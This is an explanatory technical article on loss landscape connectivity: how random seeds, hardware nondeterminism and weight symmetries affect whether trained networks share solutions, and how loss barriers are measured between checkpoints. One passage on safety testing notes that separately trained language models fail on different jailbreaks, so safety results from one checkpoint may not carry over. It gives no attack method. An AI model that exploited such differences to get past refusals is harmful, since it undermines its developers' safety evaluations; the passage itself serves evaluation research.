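# What loss landscape connectivity says about whether trained networks share solutions

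## What it could mean for two trained networks to share a solution

Research on loss landscape connectivity compares two trained neural networks of the same design by changing the internal numbers of one step by step into those of the other and recording whether performance drops along the way. This comparison is useful because training is partly random. Two runs on the same data end with different internal numbers but usually score about the same, so the scores alone don't show whether the runs learned the same thing. The answer also depends on what counts as learning the same thing.

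### Weights, loss and training

A neural network computes an output $f(\theta, x)$ from an input $x$, such as a photograph, and a long list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, its weights. The weights set how strongly signals pass between simple units called neurons, which sit in layers. The loss measures how far the outputs fall from the right answers on $n$ examples:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

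Here $y_i$ is the right answer for example $x_i$, and $\ell$ is the penalty for missing it. Training starts from random weights and lowers the loss in many small steps. At each step the program draws a small batch $B$ of examples and computes the gradient, the direction in which the loss on that batch rises fastest. It then moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction, with $\eta$ as the step size:

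$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L_B(\theta_t)$$

Large models are trained in stages. A pretraining run is one complete training of a base model from random weights; for a language model, the task is usually to predict the next word in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training from the pretrained weights on a smaller, more specific dataset. Developers of chat assistants fine-tune on instructions, preferences and safety data, a stage known as post-training. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at some moment.

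In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with about 25 million weights, on labelled photographs from ImageNet. The copies differed only in their random seed. Their accuracy on held-out ImageNet photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Any two of the fifty, which we can call A and B, are interchangeable by the usual measure of held-out accuracy.

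### What a seed fixes and what it leaves open

A seed is the number a program uses to generate a run's random choices. It usually determines the initial weights and the order of the training examples. In some set-ups, it also controls data augmentation (random crops and flips of the images) and dropout (switching off random neurons during training).

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that varying the initial weights made trained networks disagree about as much as varying any other source of randomness they tested. They varied one source at a time and held the rest fixed, with 100 runs for each source. Their networks were small classifiers with about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. Pairs of networks gave different labels to between 10.5% and 10.7% of the test images whichever source was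 varied, and to 10.7% when all were varied at once.

This happens because training strongly amplifies small differences. Summers and Dinneen changed a single weight in the first layer by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows. After three passes through the data, the accuracies of the altered and original networks differed by ten percentage points, but by the end of training both were about 90%. Over many runs, the one-bit change produced roughly as much variation as using a new set of initial weights.

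Using the same seed does not guarantee the same outcome, because computers round after every addition, so the order of a sum affects its result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. The graphics chips (GPUs) used to train networks split long sums into many parts, and the split depends on the chip, the software and the number of chips. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran a language model on four GPUs instead of two and found that some of its next-word predictions changed before any training, even though the weights were identical. The training losses then drifted apart.

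Training with the same seed on different hardware can give different results. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, point out that an ordinary processor, an NVIDIA GPU and an Apple GPU draw three different random sequences from the same seed, and that in ordinary data loaders the order of the batches changes with the number of machines sharing the work. They distinguish determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from reproducibility, which means getting the same result bit for bit on any hardware. Software libraries commonly offer determinism. According to PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2018), the official notes for a widely used training library, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across releases or platforms.

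Training can be repeated exactly, but ensuring this can slow it down. The training system of DeepSeek-V4, a large Chinese language model, is deterministic from end to end, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). Donaghy and colleagues trained a model of about a billion weights so that anyone can replay any step on other hardware, but Rhyner and colleagues report that this approach takes five to seven times as long as ordinary 16-bit training. Rhyner and colleagues' own method kept 200 training steps of an 8-billion-weight model identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips. In tests on AMD chips with the larger input sizes, it added 12% to 61% to the time per step. A developer who has not set up training in advance to be exactly repeatable should assume that a second run from the same seed will end at different weights.

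### Landscapes, basins and symmetries

The loss landscape is a network's loss as a function of all its weights. If a network had only two weights, we could draw the landscape as terrain, with position representing the weights and height representing the loss. Classifiers A and B are two low points in a landscape of 25 million dimensions. A basin is a low-loss region in which the straight line between any two networks crosses no barrier. A barrier is a stretch where the loss rises above the level expected from the losses at the two endpoints.

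Looking for a straight path of low loss between two separately trained networks is a more selective test than looking for a curved one. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues, 2025) recounts that curved paths of low loss are common, and *The Butterfly Effect* (Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues, 2025) cites theory and experiments suggesting that they may link most or all minima. If nearly every pair of networks has such a path, we learn little about any one pair by finding it.

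Two networks can compute the same function and still have no clear straight line between them, because their weights differ by a symmetry. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the network's output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) catalogues many of them. The simplest is swapping two neurons in a layer together with all their incoming and outgoing connections. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 arrangements that all compute the same function. In networks whose neurons pass positive signals unchanged and block negative ones, doubling the weights into a neuron and halving the weights out of it is also a symmetry.

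A toy network with two such neurons shows how this affects the landscape. The incoming weights are 1 and −1, and both outgoing weights are 1. For any number $x$, one neuron responds when $x$ is positive and the other when it is negative, so the output is the absolute value $|x|$. Swapping the neurons makes the incoming weights −1 and 1, and the output is still $|x|$. Halfway along the straight line between these two perfect solutions, both incoming weights are 0, so the output is 0 for every input. This creates a barrier between two networks that differ only in how their neurons are labelled.

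### Four senses of "the same solution"

People who say that two networks found the same solution may have any of four things in mind.

| Sense | Condition | What rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| Identical weights | $\theta_A = \theta_B$, number for number | One weight that differs |
| Equivalent weights | Some symmetry turns $\theta_A$ into $\theta_B$ | One input with different outputs |
| Agreement on familiar data | Outputs match on inputs like the training data | Frequent mismatches on held-out test data |
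| Agreement on unfamiliar data | Outputs, or the internal computation behind them, match on inputs unlike the training data | Mismatches on inputs chosen to be unlike the training data |

Two networks with identical weights also have equivalent weights, and networks with equivalent weights give the same output on every input, whether or not it resembles the training data. Errors come from seeing two networks do well on data like their training data and inferring that they are the same in one of these stronger senses.

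Swapping two neurons in classifier A gives a network with different weights that is equivalent to A. But when D'Amour and colleagues compared pairs such as A and B, the two classifiers gave different labels to 16% of the ImageNet test photographs, and one such photograph is enough to show that no symmetry turns one network exactly into the other. Almost any two independent runs will fail this strict test, so researchers ask the looser question of whether some symmetry brings B into the same basin as A. Failing to find one is only weak evidence that none exists, partly because the list of known symmetries may be incomplete. Zhao, Walters and colleagues (2026) were still finding new ones in *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, although they also count changes that depend on the particular data used.

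The 16% also shows that equal accuracy is a weaker condition than agreement on familiar data, though how much weaker is debatable because much of the mismatch looks like noise. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, found that repeated runs on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet make approximately independent errors, and that their accuracy on the underlying distribution of images hardly varies. This suggests that A and B differ on borderline photographs largely by chance, and that neither is better at classifying ImageNet images in general.

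On unfamiliar images, the differences between networks no longer look like noise. When D'Amour and colleagues heavily pixelated the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation of accuracy across networks rose from 0.1 to 2.4 points. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, pairs of networks gave different labels to 51% of the images. Part of the increase in disagreement follows from lower accuracy, since networks that make more mistakes have more ways to differ. But the networks' accuracies also varied more than they would if errors were scattered randomly, which was not the case on ImageNet. A larger classifier, fine-tuned thirty times from one set of pretrained weights, showed a milder form of the same pattern, with mismatches on 6% of ImageNet and 25% of ObjectNet.

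The same team compared two eye-disease classifiers that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The classifiers' probabilities were almost equally well calibrated on retinal photographs from the four camera types in their training data. Their calibration differed markedly on a fifth type, a difference that no test on the first four would have revealed.

Seeds do not always matter this much. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021) reports that accuracy on shifted image data closely follows ordinary test accuracy for many kinds of shift, with clear exceptions. However, two networks can be equally accurate on unfamiliar data and still give different answers.

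An experiment with brackets shows clearly how networks that agree on familiar data can differ on unfamiliar data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. One accepts any string with as many opening as closing brackets, and the other accepts only properly nested strings. Every network reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings, so any two of them agreed on at least 98% of those. The researchers then tested the networks on strings that had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but were not properly nested. Some networks accepted them, others rejected them, and a small group judged by the first bracket alone. The number of layers and a training penalty on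 large weights had the most influence on which rule a network followed, but the seed also mattered.

Networks that behave similarly can still compute differently inside. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, Mutlu (2026) trained pairs of small digit classifiers from the same initial weights. The two networks in each pair learned two tasks in opposite orders, then received identical training. In sixteen of twenty pairs, their accuracies ended within 0.2 points of each other. They still gave different labels to about 3% of images, and their internal representations, the patterns of neuron activity that the images produce, remained measurably different. Yet simple classifiers trained on either network's representations performed almost equally well, given enough labelled examples. The two networks therefore held much the same information in different arrangements,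 which shows that networks can differ in mechanism without differing in what they can do.

### Why the sense matters for a safety test

Safety testers usually examine one checkpoint. Their results would all apply to the next training run if it produced identical or equivalent weights. If the two networks agree only on familiar data, the new one is just as useful for ordinary requests, but the safety results may not apply to it, because jailbreaks (prompts built to get a model past its refusals) are often deliberately unlike ordinary requests. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found that models from separate pretraining runs on the same data, with the same safety training, failed on noticeably different prompts. Repeating a run with the same seed made the failures only slightly more similar.

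Choosing the seed that does best on one test set does not guarantee good results on another. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) studies image classifiers whose labels can be proven not to change when an image is altered slightly. For handwritten digits, the seeds that did well on one test set also did well on another, with correlations of at least 96.6%. For a set of Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%.

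The easiest first check on two networks is to measure the loss along the straight line between their weights. The next step is to find out whether they share any training history, because a common starting point makes a barrier, or rise in loss along that line, much less likely. If they share none, a barrier is weak evidence that their solutions differ until someone has searched for a symmetry that removes it, which is harder for language models than for small image classifiers. Even when there is no barrier, the check covers only average loss, usually on familiar data, so the two networks still need to be compared directly on unfamiliar inputs. For safety-trained models, that means comparing refusals prompt by prompt across several runs. It is harder to judge whether a learned goal would recur, because that depends on how much the path of training affects the result. Merging two safety-tuned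 models by averaging their weights requires that there be no barrier between them, and the merged model must then be tested afresh.

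## How to measure the loss barrier between two networks

Measuring a loss barrier requires no training, only two checkpoints of the same design, some data and a few dozen evaluations at most. If the two networks have weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the network at position $\lambda$ on the straight line between them has the weights

$$\theta_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\theta_A + \lambda\,\theta_B$$

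The number $\lambda$ is the interpolation coefficient, which runs from 0 at A to 1 at B. A weight of 0.2 in A and 0.6 in B becomes 0.3 at $\lambda = 0.25$. The measurement then has four steps:

1. Choose a dataset, and use the same examples at every position.
2. Choose values of $\lambda$ from 0 to 1, including both ends.
3. Build the mixed weights at each value and compute their loss.
4. Subtract a baseline from each loss and take the largest result.

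### Two baselines

The baseline is the loss that the endpoints would lead one to expect, and researchers calculate it in two ways. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, subtracted the average of the two endpoints. They worked with error rates, but the same formula serves for loss:

$$B_{\text{mean}} = \max_{\lambda}\, L(\theta_\lambda) - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big)$$

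Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, let the baseline slope from one endpoint's loss to the other's:

$$B_{\text{weighted}} = \max_{\lambda}\Big[L(\theta_\lambda) - \big((1-\lambda)L(\theta_A) + \lambda L(\theta_B)\big)\Big]$$

The two baselines are equal at the midpoint. Elsewhere they differ by $(\lambda - \tfrac{1}{2})(L(\theta_B) - L(\theta_A))$, so the two barriers differ by at most half the gap between the endpoint losses. The choice of formula therefore matters little when the endpoints have similar losses.

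When the endpoints have unequal losses, the mean baseline can give a positive barrier even if the loss along the path never exceeds that of the worse endpoint. Suppose the loss rises linearly from 1.0 at A to 2.0 at B. The mean baseline is 1.5, so the barrier is 0.5, whereas the weighted baseline gives a barrier of zero. *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026) accordingly states the mean version only for networks with similar losses. *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) uses another variant, which divides the rise by a scaling term, so it helps to check the definitions before comparing barriers from different papers.

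Two networks with similar loss have linear mode connectivity if the barrier between them is close to zero. Researchers have to judge how close is close enough. Frankle and colleagues counted networks as connected if error rose by less than two percentage points, which allowed for noise and matched the rises that earlier researchers had found along curved paths.

### A worked example with two language models

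Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, interpolated between two versions of Pythia-1B, a public language model with about a billion weights. One version was trained on a text collection called the Pile, and the other on the same collection with duplicates removed. They tested on text from Wikipedia articles.

Their tables give perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 17.69 means that the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 18 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words). Taking the natural logarithm turns perplexity back into loss, in units called nats. The two endpoints have perplexities of 17.69 and 17.63, and the network halfway between them has a perplexity of about 1,760:

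$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\ln 17.69 + \ln 17.63) \approx 2.87, \qquad \ln 1760 \approx 7.47$$

$$B \approx 7.47 - 2.87 = 4.60 \text{ nats}$$

The peak is at the midpoint, so both baselines give the same barrier. A rise of 4.60 nats multiplies perplexity by about 100, which means the midpoint network typically assigns the correct next token about a hundredth of the probability that either endpoint does.

The table covers the whole line between the two networks. Its last two columns are for the same pair after matching, which means choosing the symmetry that aligns one network's weights with the other's before interpolating. Because a symmetry doesn't change a network's outputs, matching changes only the results between the endpoints.

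| λ | Perplexity, unmatched | Loss, unmatched | Perplexity, matched | Loss, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 17.69 | 2.87 | 17.69 | 2.87 |
| 0.1 | 23.82 | 3.17 | 12.99 | 2.56 |
| 0.2 | 76.79 | 4.34 | 13.73 | 2.62 |
| 0.3 | 367 | 5.91 | 16.15 | 2.78 |
| 0.4 | 1,170 | 7.06 | 19.76 | 2.98 |
| 0.5 | 1,760 | 7.47 | 22.25 | 3.10 |
| 0.6 | 1,110 | 7.01 | 20.11 | 3.00 |
| 0.7 | 348 | 5.85 | 16.47 | 2.80 |
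| 0.8 | 72.13 | 4.28 | 13.91 | 2.63 |
| 0.9 | 23.49 | 3.16 | 13.12 | 2.57 |
| 1.0 | 17.63 | 2.87 | 17.64 | 2.87 |

The matched barrier is 3.10 minus 2.87, or 0.23 nats. Near both ends of the path, the loss drops well below that of either original model. One likely reason is that Li and Shen tuned the matching on Wikipedia text, which let the mixed networks adapt to the kind of text in the test.

### Which data to use

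Training and test data often give similar barriers, as they did for three of the smaller image classifiers that Frankle and colleagues studied. For two larger ones trained on ImageNet, the barriers were slightly higher on training data. For one of these, Inception-v3, the difference was enough that some pairs of networks met the two-point limit on test data but none did on training data.

The gap can be much wider. Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026), in *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, trained a small transformer to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 97. Its loss on the random half of the sums used for training fell early, but its loss on the other half stayed high until it learned to answer those sums much later, a delay that researchers call grokking. When the researchers always put $a+b$ and $b+a$ in the same half, accuracy on the unseen half stayed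 low throughout all ten runs. If training loss stayed flat along the line between two such networks, that would not be evidence that either had learned to add.

Held-out data is the better default, but it has limits too. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) studied copies of the language model BERT that were fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some copies relied on a shortcut, answering yes whenever the two sentences shared the same words. On the lines between these copies and better ones, loss rose to a peak on ordinary held-out sentences but had no matching peak on sentences designed to expose the shortcut. Anyone who cares about behaviour on unfamiliar inputs therefore has to measure loss along the line on those inputs as well.

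### Loss or accuracy

Accuracy is easier to interpret than loss. It also has fixed limits, so the accuracy barrier defined in *Improving Model Fusion by Training-time Neuron Alignment with Fixed Neuron Anchors* (2024) always lies between 0 and 1, whereas a loss barrier has no upper limit. But once accuracy falls close to chance, it can no longer show which parts of the path are worse than others. Between the two largest unmatched image classifiers that Li and Shen tested, accuracy started at 86% and ended at 83%, but stayed below 0.5% from $\lambda = 0.3$ to $\lambda = 0.7$. Random guessing among the thousand ImageNet categories would score 0.1%.

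Loss also depends on a classifier's confidence, which accuracy doesn't measure. Halving a classifier's internal scores for every category leaves its top choice the same but lowers the probability of that choice, which changes the loss. A loss barrier can therefore appear where the predicted labels barely change. Part of that barrier may arise because averaging the weights dampens the neurons' activity, which researchers can sometimes correct. Juneja and colleagues also found mixed networks with lower loss than the endpoints but no consistent gain in accuracy. Because the two measures can disagree in either direction, it makes sense to report both.

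### How finely to sample the line

Frankle and colleagues used 30 values of $\lambda$ and Kiss and colleagues used 25. Juneja and colleagues used steps of 0.1, as did Li and Shen. Some shortcuts, such as testing only the midpoint, are riskier.

There is a reason to expect the peak near the middle. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so for short distances the loss grows with the curvature and with the square of the distance. Singh, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *Landscaping Linear Mode Connectivity*, wrote down this approximation from each end of the line and combined the two. If the curvature is similar at both ends, the rise above the weighted baseline is roughly

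$$B(\lambda) \approx \frac{\lambda(1-\lambda)}{2}\; d^\top H\, d, \qquad d = \theta_B - \theta_A$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, and $d^\top H d$ combines the curvature along the line with the squared distance between the networks. The factor $\lambda(1-\lambda)$ is largest at $\lambda = 1/2$. The formula implies that barriers are higher when the networks are further apart or their valleys are steeper.

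The formula's predictions were in the right range for the small image classifiers that Singh and colleagues tested, but cases where it fails are easy to find. They describe a toy landscape with a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $(\theta^2 - 1)^2$, which has minima at −1 and 1. The curvature at each minimum is 8 and the squared distance between the minima is 4, so the formula predicts a barrier of 4, but the true height at the midpoint is 1.

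The loss peak can also be off-centre in real networks. For a matched pair of Pythia models with 160 million weights, Li and Shen list perplexities of 71.27 and 64.67 at the ends, 82.47 at $\lambda = 0.4$ and 73.33 at the midpoint. The full set of points gives a barrier of 0.19 nats with the mean baseline and 0.18 with the weighted one, while the midpoint alone gives 0.08.

A coarse grid can miss the peak, so it may underestimate the barrier on a given set of examples but can't overestimate it. Using few examples tends to inflate the barrier, because the largest of several noisy loss estimates is usually too high. Juneja and colleagues used 512 examples for each pair of networks. Halving that number left their networks in the same groups but weakened the link between group and behaviour.

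### The convexity gap

The barrier can be small even when the path has a large bump, if the loss falls before it rises. This happens in the matched columns of the table, where the loss climbs from 2.56 at $\lambda = 0.1$ to 3.10 and then falls to 2.57 at $\lambda = 0.9$. The rise on that stretch is 0.53 nats, more than twice the barrier of 0.23 between the original endpoints.

Juneja and colleagues proposed a measure that detects such bumps. Their convexity gap is the largest weighted barrier on any stretch of the line:

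$$CG(\theta_A, \theta_B) = \max_{\beta,\gamma \in [0,1]} B_{\text{weighted}}(\theta_\beta, \theta_\gamma)$$

The convexity gap can be calculated from the losses already computed along the line. It is never smaller than the weighted barrier, and it can be large even when the barrier is close to zero. For the matched Pythia models with 70 million weights, the perplexities in Li and Shen give a barrier of 0.06 nats and a convexity gap of about 0.45. The two models are nearly connected as measured by the barrier, but the convexity gap shows a clear hill between two networks with lower loss.

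A loss curve can stay below the weighted baseline and still have a bump in the middle, so Singh and colleagues are too generous in treating such a curve as a sign that the loss is convex (bowl-shaped) on that line. A convexity gap of zero rules out bumps. Clustering the fine-tuned text classifiers by this gap also gave clearer clusters than using the ordinary barrier.

Neither measure is enough for three networks. The loss can be flat along the line between each pair of networks A, B and C, yet higher at the average of all three, which lies inside the triangle those lines form. For example, let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the shares of the three networks in a mixture, adding up to 1, and let the loss be $27abc$. The loss is zero on every edge, where at least one share is zero, but 1 at the centre, where each share is a third.

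Juneja and colleagues saw a milder version of this in real networks. On planes through three of their fine-tuned models, the loss rose in the middle even when all three models were of the same kind, and it rose more when they were of different kinds. They therefore define a convex basin more strictly, as a region where the loss of any mixture of any number of networks exceeds the weighted average of their losses by at most a small tolerance $\epsilon$. Anyone planning to average three or more models should measure the loss of the average itself, whatever the pairwise barriers are.

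### Accuracy gains near the ends

The dips in the Pythia table may be partly due to tuning on similar text, but Kiss and colleagues found smaller improvements near the ends without such tuning. They trained 100 copies of ResNet-20, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10 from different seeds, with 16 times the usual number of channels in each layer. They then divided the networks into 50 pairs and matched each pair by comparing only the weights.

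With $\lambda = 0.1$, chosen from results on the training images, the networks a tenth of the way in from each end had test accuracy on average 0.18 percentage points higher than the nearer endpoint, or about 18 more correct images in 10,000. In a separate comparison, with $\lambda$ chosen on images set aside for the purpose, test loss also fell, from about 0.235 to 0.222.

The direction of the move matters. With the same $\lambda$, moving toward a random point at the same distance lowered accuracy by only 0.002 points. Moving toward an unmatched network lowered it by 0.07 points, and moving toward a matched network after randomly reversing about half the weight changes lowered it by 0.08. Picking the best point after the fact can also be misleading. When the researchers chose $\lambda$ on the test images, even random directions seemed to give a gain of 0.03 points.

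There is little sign that network A picks up some of what B has learned. Near A, the mixed network corrected about 60 of A's mistakes and got about 40 of A's right answers wrong. About 41 of the corrected answers matched B's first choice, and about 39 matched the first choice of an unrelated third network. Kiss and colleagues suggest that moving toward B sharpens A's existing decisions, but they leave the cause open. The effect also depends on network width. It was 0.05 points at four times the usual width and negligible at the usual width, where large barriers remain after matching.

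The barrier depends only on the worst point on the line, so it can be zero both for a pair whose loss is constant along the line and for a pair whose mixtures have lower loss than both endpoints. Plotting the whole curve requires no extra computation and also shows the best point, which may matter more than the worst for merging.

### Why a curved path says much less

A high barrier on the straight line between two networks doesn't rule out a low-loss path that curves around it. If we add a second weight to the toy landscape, so that the loss is $(u^2 + v^2 - 1)^2$, every point on the circle of radius 1 has zero loss. The loss still rises to 1 along the straight line from $(-1, 0)$ to $(1, 0)$, but it stays at zero along the circle.

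In 2018, two groups found low-loss paths between separately trained image classifiers. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues, in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, trained simple curves between fixed endpoints to keep the loss low where the straight line had high loss. Draxler, Veschgini and colleagues, in *Essentially No Barriers in Neural Network Energy Landscape*, started from the straight line and bent it by inserting points and training them. Benton, Maddox and colleagues (2021), in *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling*, later joined many networks through low-loss regions of several dimensions. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports paths for nine families of image classifiers, including between networks trained with different settings.

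Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, found curved paths for two other kinds of model, one that generates pictures of flowers and one that matches photographs to captions. To build each path, they started from one network, moved some of its layers a small step toward the other, and rescaled the weights. They then trained the result until its loss was low again or it reached a training limit. They repeated these steps thousands of times, moving more of the layers as they went. Computing the two paths took 59 and 77 hours on a single graphics chip.

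Because training brings the loss back down after each step, a path like this shows that good networks exist all along a route between the endpoints. It gives little evidence about whether the endpoints have anything in common, and Frankle and colleagues expected such paths even between pairs whose straight-line mixtures did no better than guessing. A straight line has no adjustable points between its endpoints. Matching allows some adjustment, but only through changes that leave both endpoints' outputs unchanged.

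Low training loss along a curve doesn't guarantee that the networks on it perform well by other measures either. For the flower generator, Yao and colleagues kept training loss below 0.04 along the whole curve, but test loss peaked at 0.15, and the networks along the curve generally produced worse pictures than the endpoints did. Juneja and colleagues built a curve between a text classifier that used the word-overlap shortcut and one that relied on it less. Loss stayed nearly constant along the curve on ordinary sentences but rose to peaks on sentences designed to expose the shortcut.

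## Checking whether runs from a shared starting point stay in one basin

Two networks copied from the same partly trained network are much more likely to be connected by a straight path of low loss through weight space than two trained separately from the start. For small image classifiers, sharing the first few percent of training can be enough. Whether language models will be connected this way is harder to predict, even when they share an entire pretraining run.

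### Copying a network partway through training

To find out how much training two networks need to share, Frankle and colleagues ran what later researchers call a spawning experiment:

1. Start a network from random weights and train it for $k$ steps.
2. Make two copies of it.
3. Train both copies to the end, each with its own order of examples and its own random crops and flips.
4. Measure the barrier between the finished copies.
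5. Repeat with other values of $k$.

If $k$ is zero, the copies share only their random initial weights. If $k$ covers the whole run, the copies are identical and have no barrier between them, so any barrier at $k = 0$ must disappear somewhere in between.

Sharing the initial weights kept the copies connected only for LeNet, a small classifier of handwritten digits, whose error rose by less than one percentage point along the line between them. For the four larger classifiers, error rose to the level of random guessing. The table shows how long each network had to train before being copied so that the copies met the two-point limit on test error. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

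| Network | Images | Shared training needed | Share of the full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | None | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1,000 steps | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 2,000 steps | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 28 epochs | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 18 epochs | 20% |

These times were measured on image classifiers and training recipes from 2020 or earlier, and there is no reason to expect the same percentages in a modern language model.

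A later split also leaves the copies less time to drift apart, which could have produced the same pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues restarted the learning-rate schedule (which sets the size of the training steps) after the split and gave every copy a full-length run. The barriers for ResNet-20 and VGG-16 were indistinguishable from before, so the state of the network at the split mattered, rather than the time left to train.

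Frankle and colleagues also pruned their networks by deleting the smallest weights after training, then reset the remaining weights to their values at step $k$ and trained again. The sparsest pruned networks regained full accuracy only when two retrained copies had no barrier between them. A pruned ResNet-50 reset to its initial weights fell 2.4 points short, but resetting it to its weights from early in training closed the gap.

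To find out when the barrier forms, Singh and colleagues split a ResNet-20 at the start of training and after 1, 2 and 15 epochs, then tracked the training error on the line between the copies as they trained. Copies split at the start had a wide barrier between them throughout. Copies split a little later descended together at first, but within 10 to 20 epochs a lower barrier formed between them and lasted until the end of training. Copies split after 15 epochs had only a small barrier. Singh and colleagues compare the copies to two hikers descending a mountain in fog, who may end up on opposite sides if they lose each other near the summit but are probably on the same slope if they do so lower down. The researchers leave open whether an early measurement could predict the barrier's final height.

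### A flat line that training would not cross

Low loss all along the line doesn't mean that further training could move one copy to the other. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025) repeated the spawning experiment with ResNet-20 in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, measuring both the height and the curvature of the loss. The loss barrier shrank quickly as the split came later. But the curvature still rose in the middle of the line for later splits, even though the loss there was already nearly flat. A deeper network, ResNet-110, behaved similarly on a harder set of images.

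The curvature matters because training is noisy. Imagine a valley with a level floor whose walls close in toward the middle. If $y$ is the position along the valley and $x$ the distance from its centre line, the loss is

$$V(x,y) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,g(y)\,x^2$$

where $g(y)$ is larger where the valley is narrower. Each random batch knocks the network a little way up one of the walls. The slope there points partly back toward the wider end, and on average this produces a push along the floor proportional to $T\,g'(y)/g(y)$. The strength of the noise, $T$, grows with the step size and falls with the batch size.

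Di Carlo and colleagues observed networks drifting along curved low-loss paths between separately trained classifiers. They started networks partway along a path and kept them on it during training. The networks moved back toward the end of the path, faster with smaller batches and larger steps. In one experiment, they did so even though the loss was rising slightly. Two networks in one basin would therefore not necessarily merge if training continued.

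### The butterfly effect

In a spawning experiment the copies receive different random choices at every step after the split, so we can't tell how small a difference would have been enough. Kwok and colleagues removed all of that noise. They trained a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 up to time $t$, copied it, and changed the weights of one copy once:

$$\theta'_t = \theta_t + \sigma\,\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a change scaled to be as large as the network's initial weights, and $\sigma$ sets how much of it to apply. Both copies then trained on the same batches with the same crops and flips, on hardware set to compute deterministically. The researchers confirmed that the copies finished identical when no change was applied.

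The change was either a batch perturbation or a Gaussian perturbation. A batch perturbation followed the gradient of one extra batch, much like an additional training step. A Gaussian perturbation was random noise with the same spread as the initial weights.

At the start of training, a batch perturbation with $\sigma = 0.0001$, or 0.01% of the size of the initial weights, produced a large barrier. That perturbation was spread over many weights, so the researchers restricted the change to fewer and fewer of them. A barrier still appeared when they altered a single weight, by an amount well below the rounding noise of ordinary hardware. For a small classifier like this one, repeating a run with the same seed but slightly different arithmetic can therefore lead to another basin.

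This extreme sensitivity was brief. The same changes made 0.5% of the way through training, about 125 steps into a run of 25,000, led to much lower barriers. By the halfway point, only changes about a tenth as large as the initial weights left any barrier.

These results are compatible with the 3% that Frankle and colleagues found for ResNet-20, because copies that keep receiving different batches have many more chances to separate than copies that differ by a single change. Kwok and colleagues ran both experiments side by side and found that the barrier from a single change was a lower limit on the barrier from ordinary training noise.

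At the start of training, both kinds of perturbation produced high barriers, so the direction of the change made little difference. This suggests that the untrained state of the network caused the barriers. Later in training, the direction did matter.

Raising the learning rate more gradually at the beginning of training reduced the sensitivity, as did using a wider network with fewer layers, but even the two together did not remove the barriers from changes made at the start. Adam, a training method that adapts the step size for each weight, made the networks more sensitive. The paper's main text and appendix contradict each other on the effects of batch size and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), so neither account is reliable. The name "butterfly effect" overstates the result, because neither the distance between the copies nor the barrier grew exponentially over training, as a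 small difference does in a textbook chaotic system.

A barrier between two copies could arise just because their neurons ended up in a different order. Kwok and colleagues tested this by matching the neurons by their weights, using an algorithm explained in the next section, and the barriers did not fall. They infer that the copies differ in function, because the same algorithm lowers barriers at least somewhat between networks trained from different random weights and so should have helped here if reordering were the cause. They also found that pairs with higher barriers had less similar activity in their last hidden layers.

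They acknowledge that a better matching that takes more compute might still reduce the barriers, so the inference depends partly on a search that failed to find one. The neuron activity evidence doesn't depend on that search, but it doesn't cleanly separate the two cases, because even copies with no barrier between them differed somewhat in activity.

### Fine-tuning from one pretrained model

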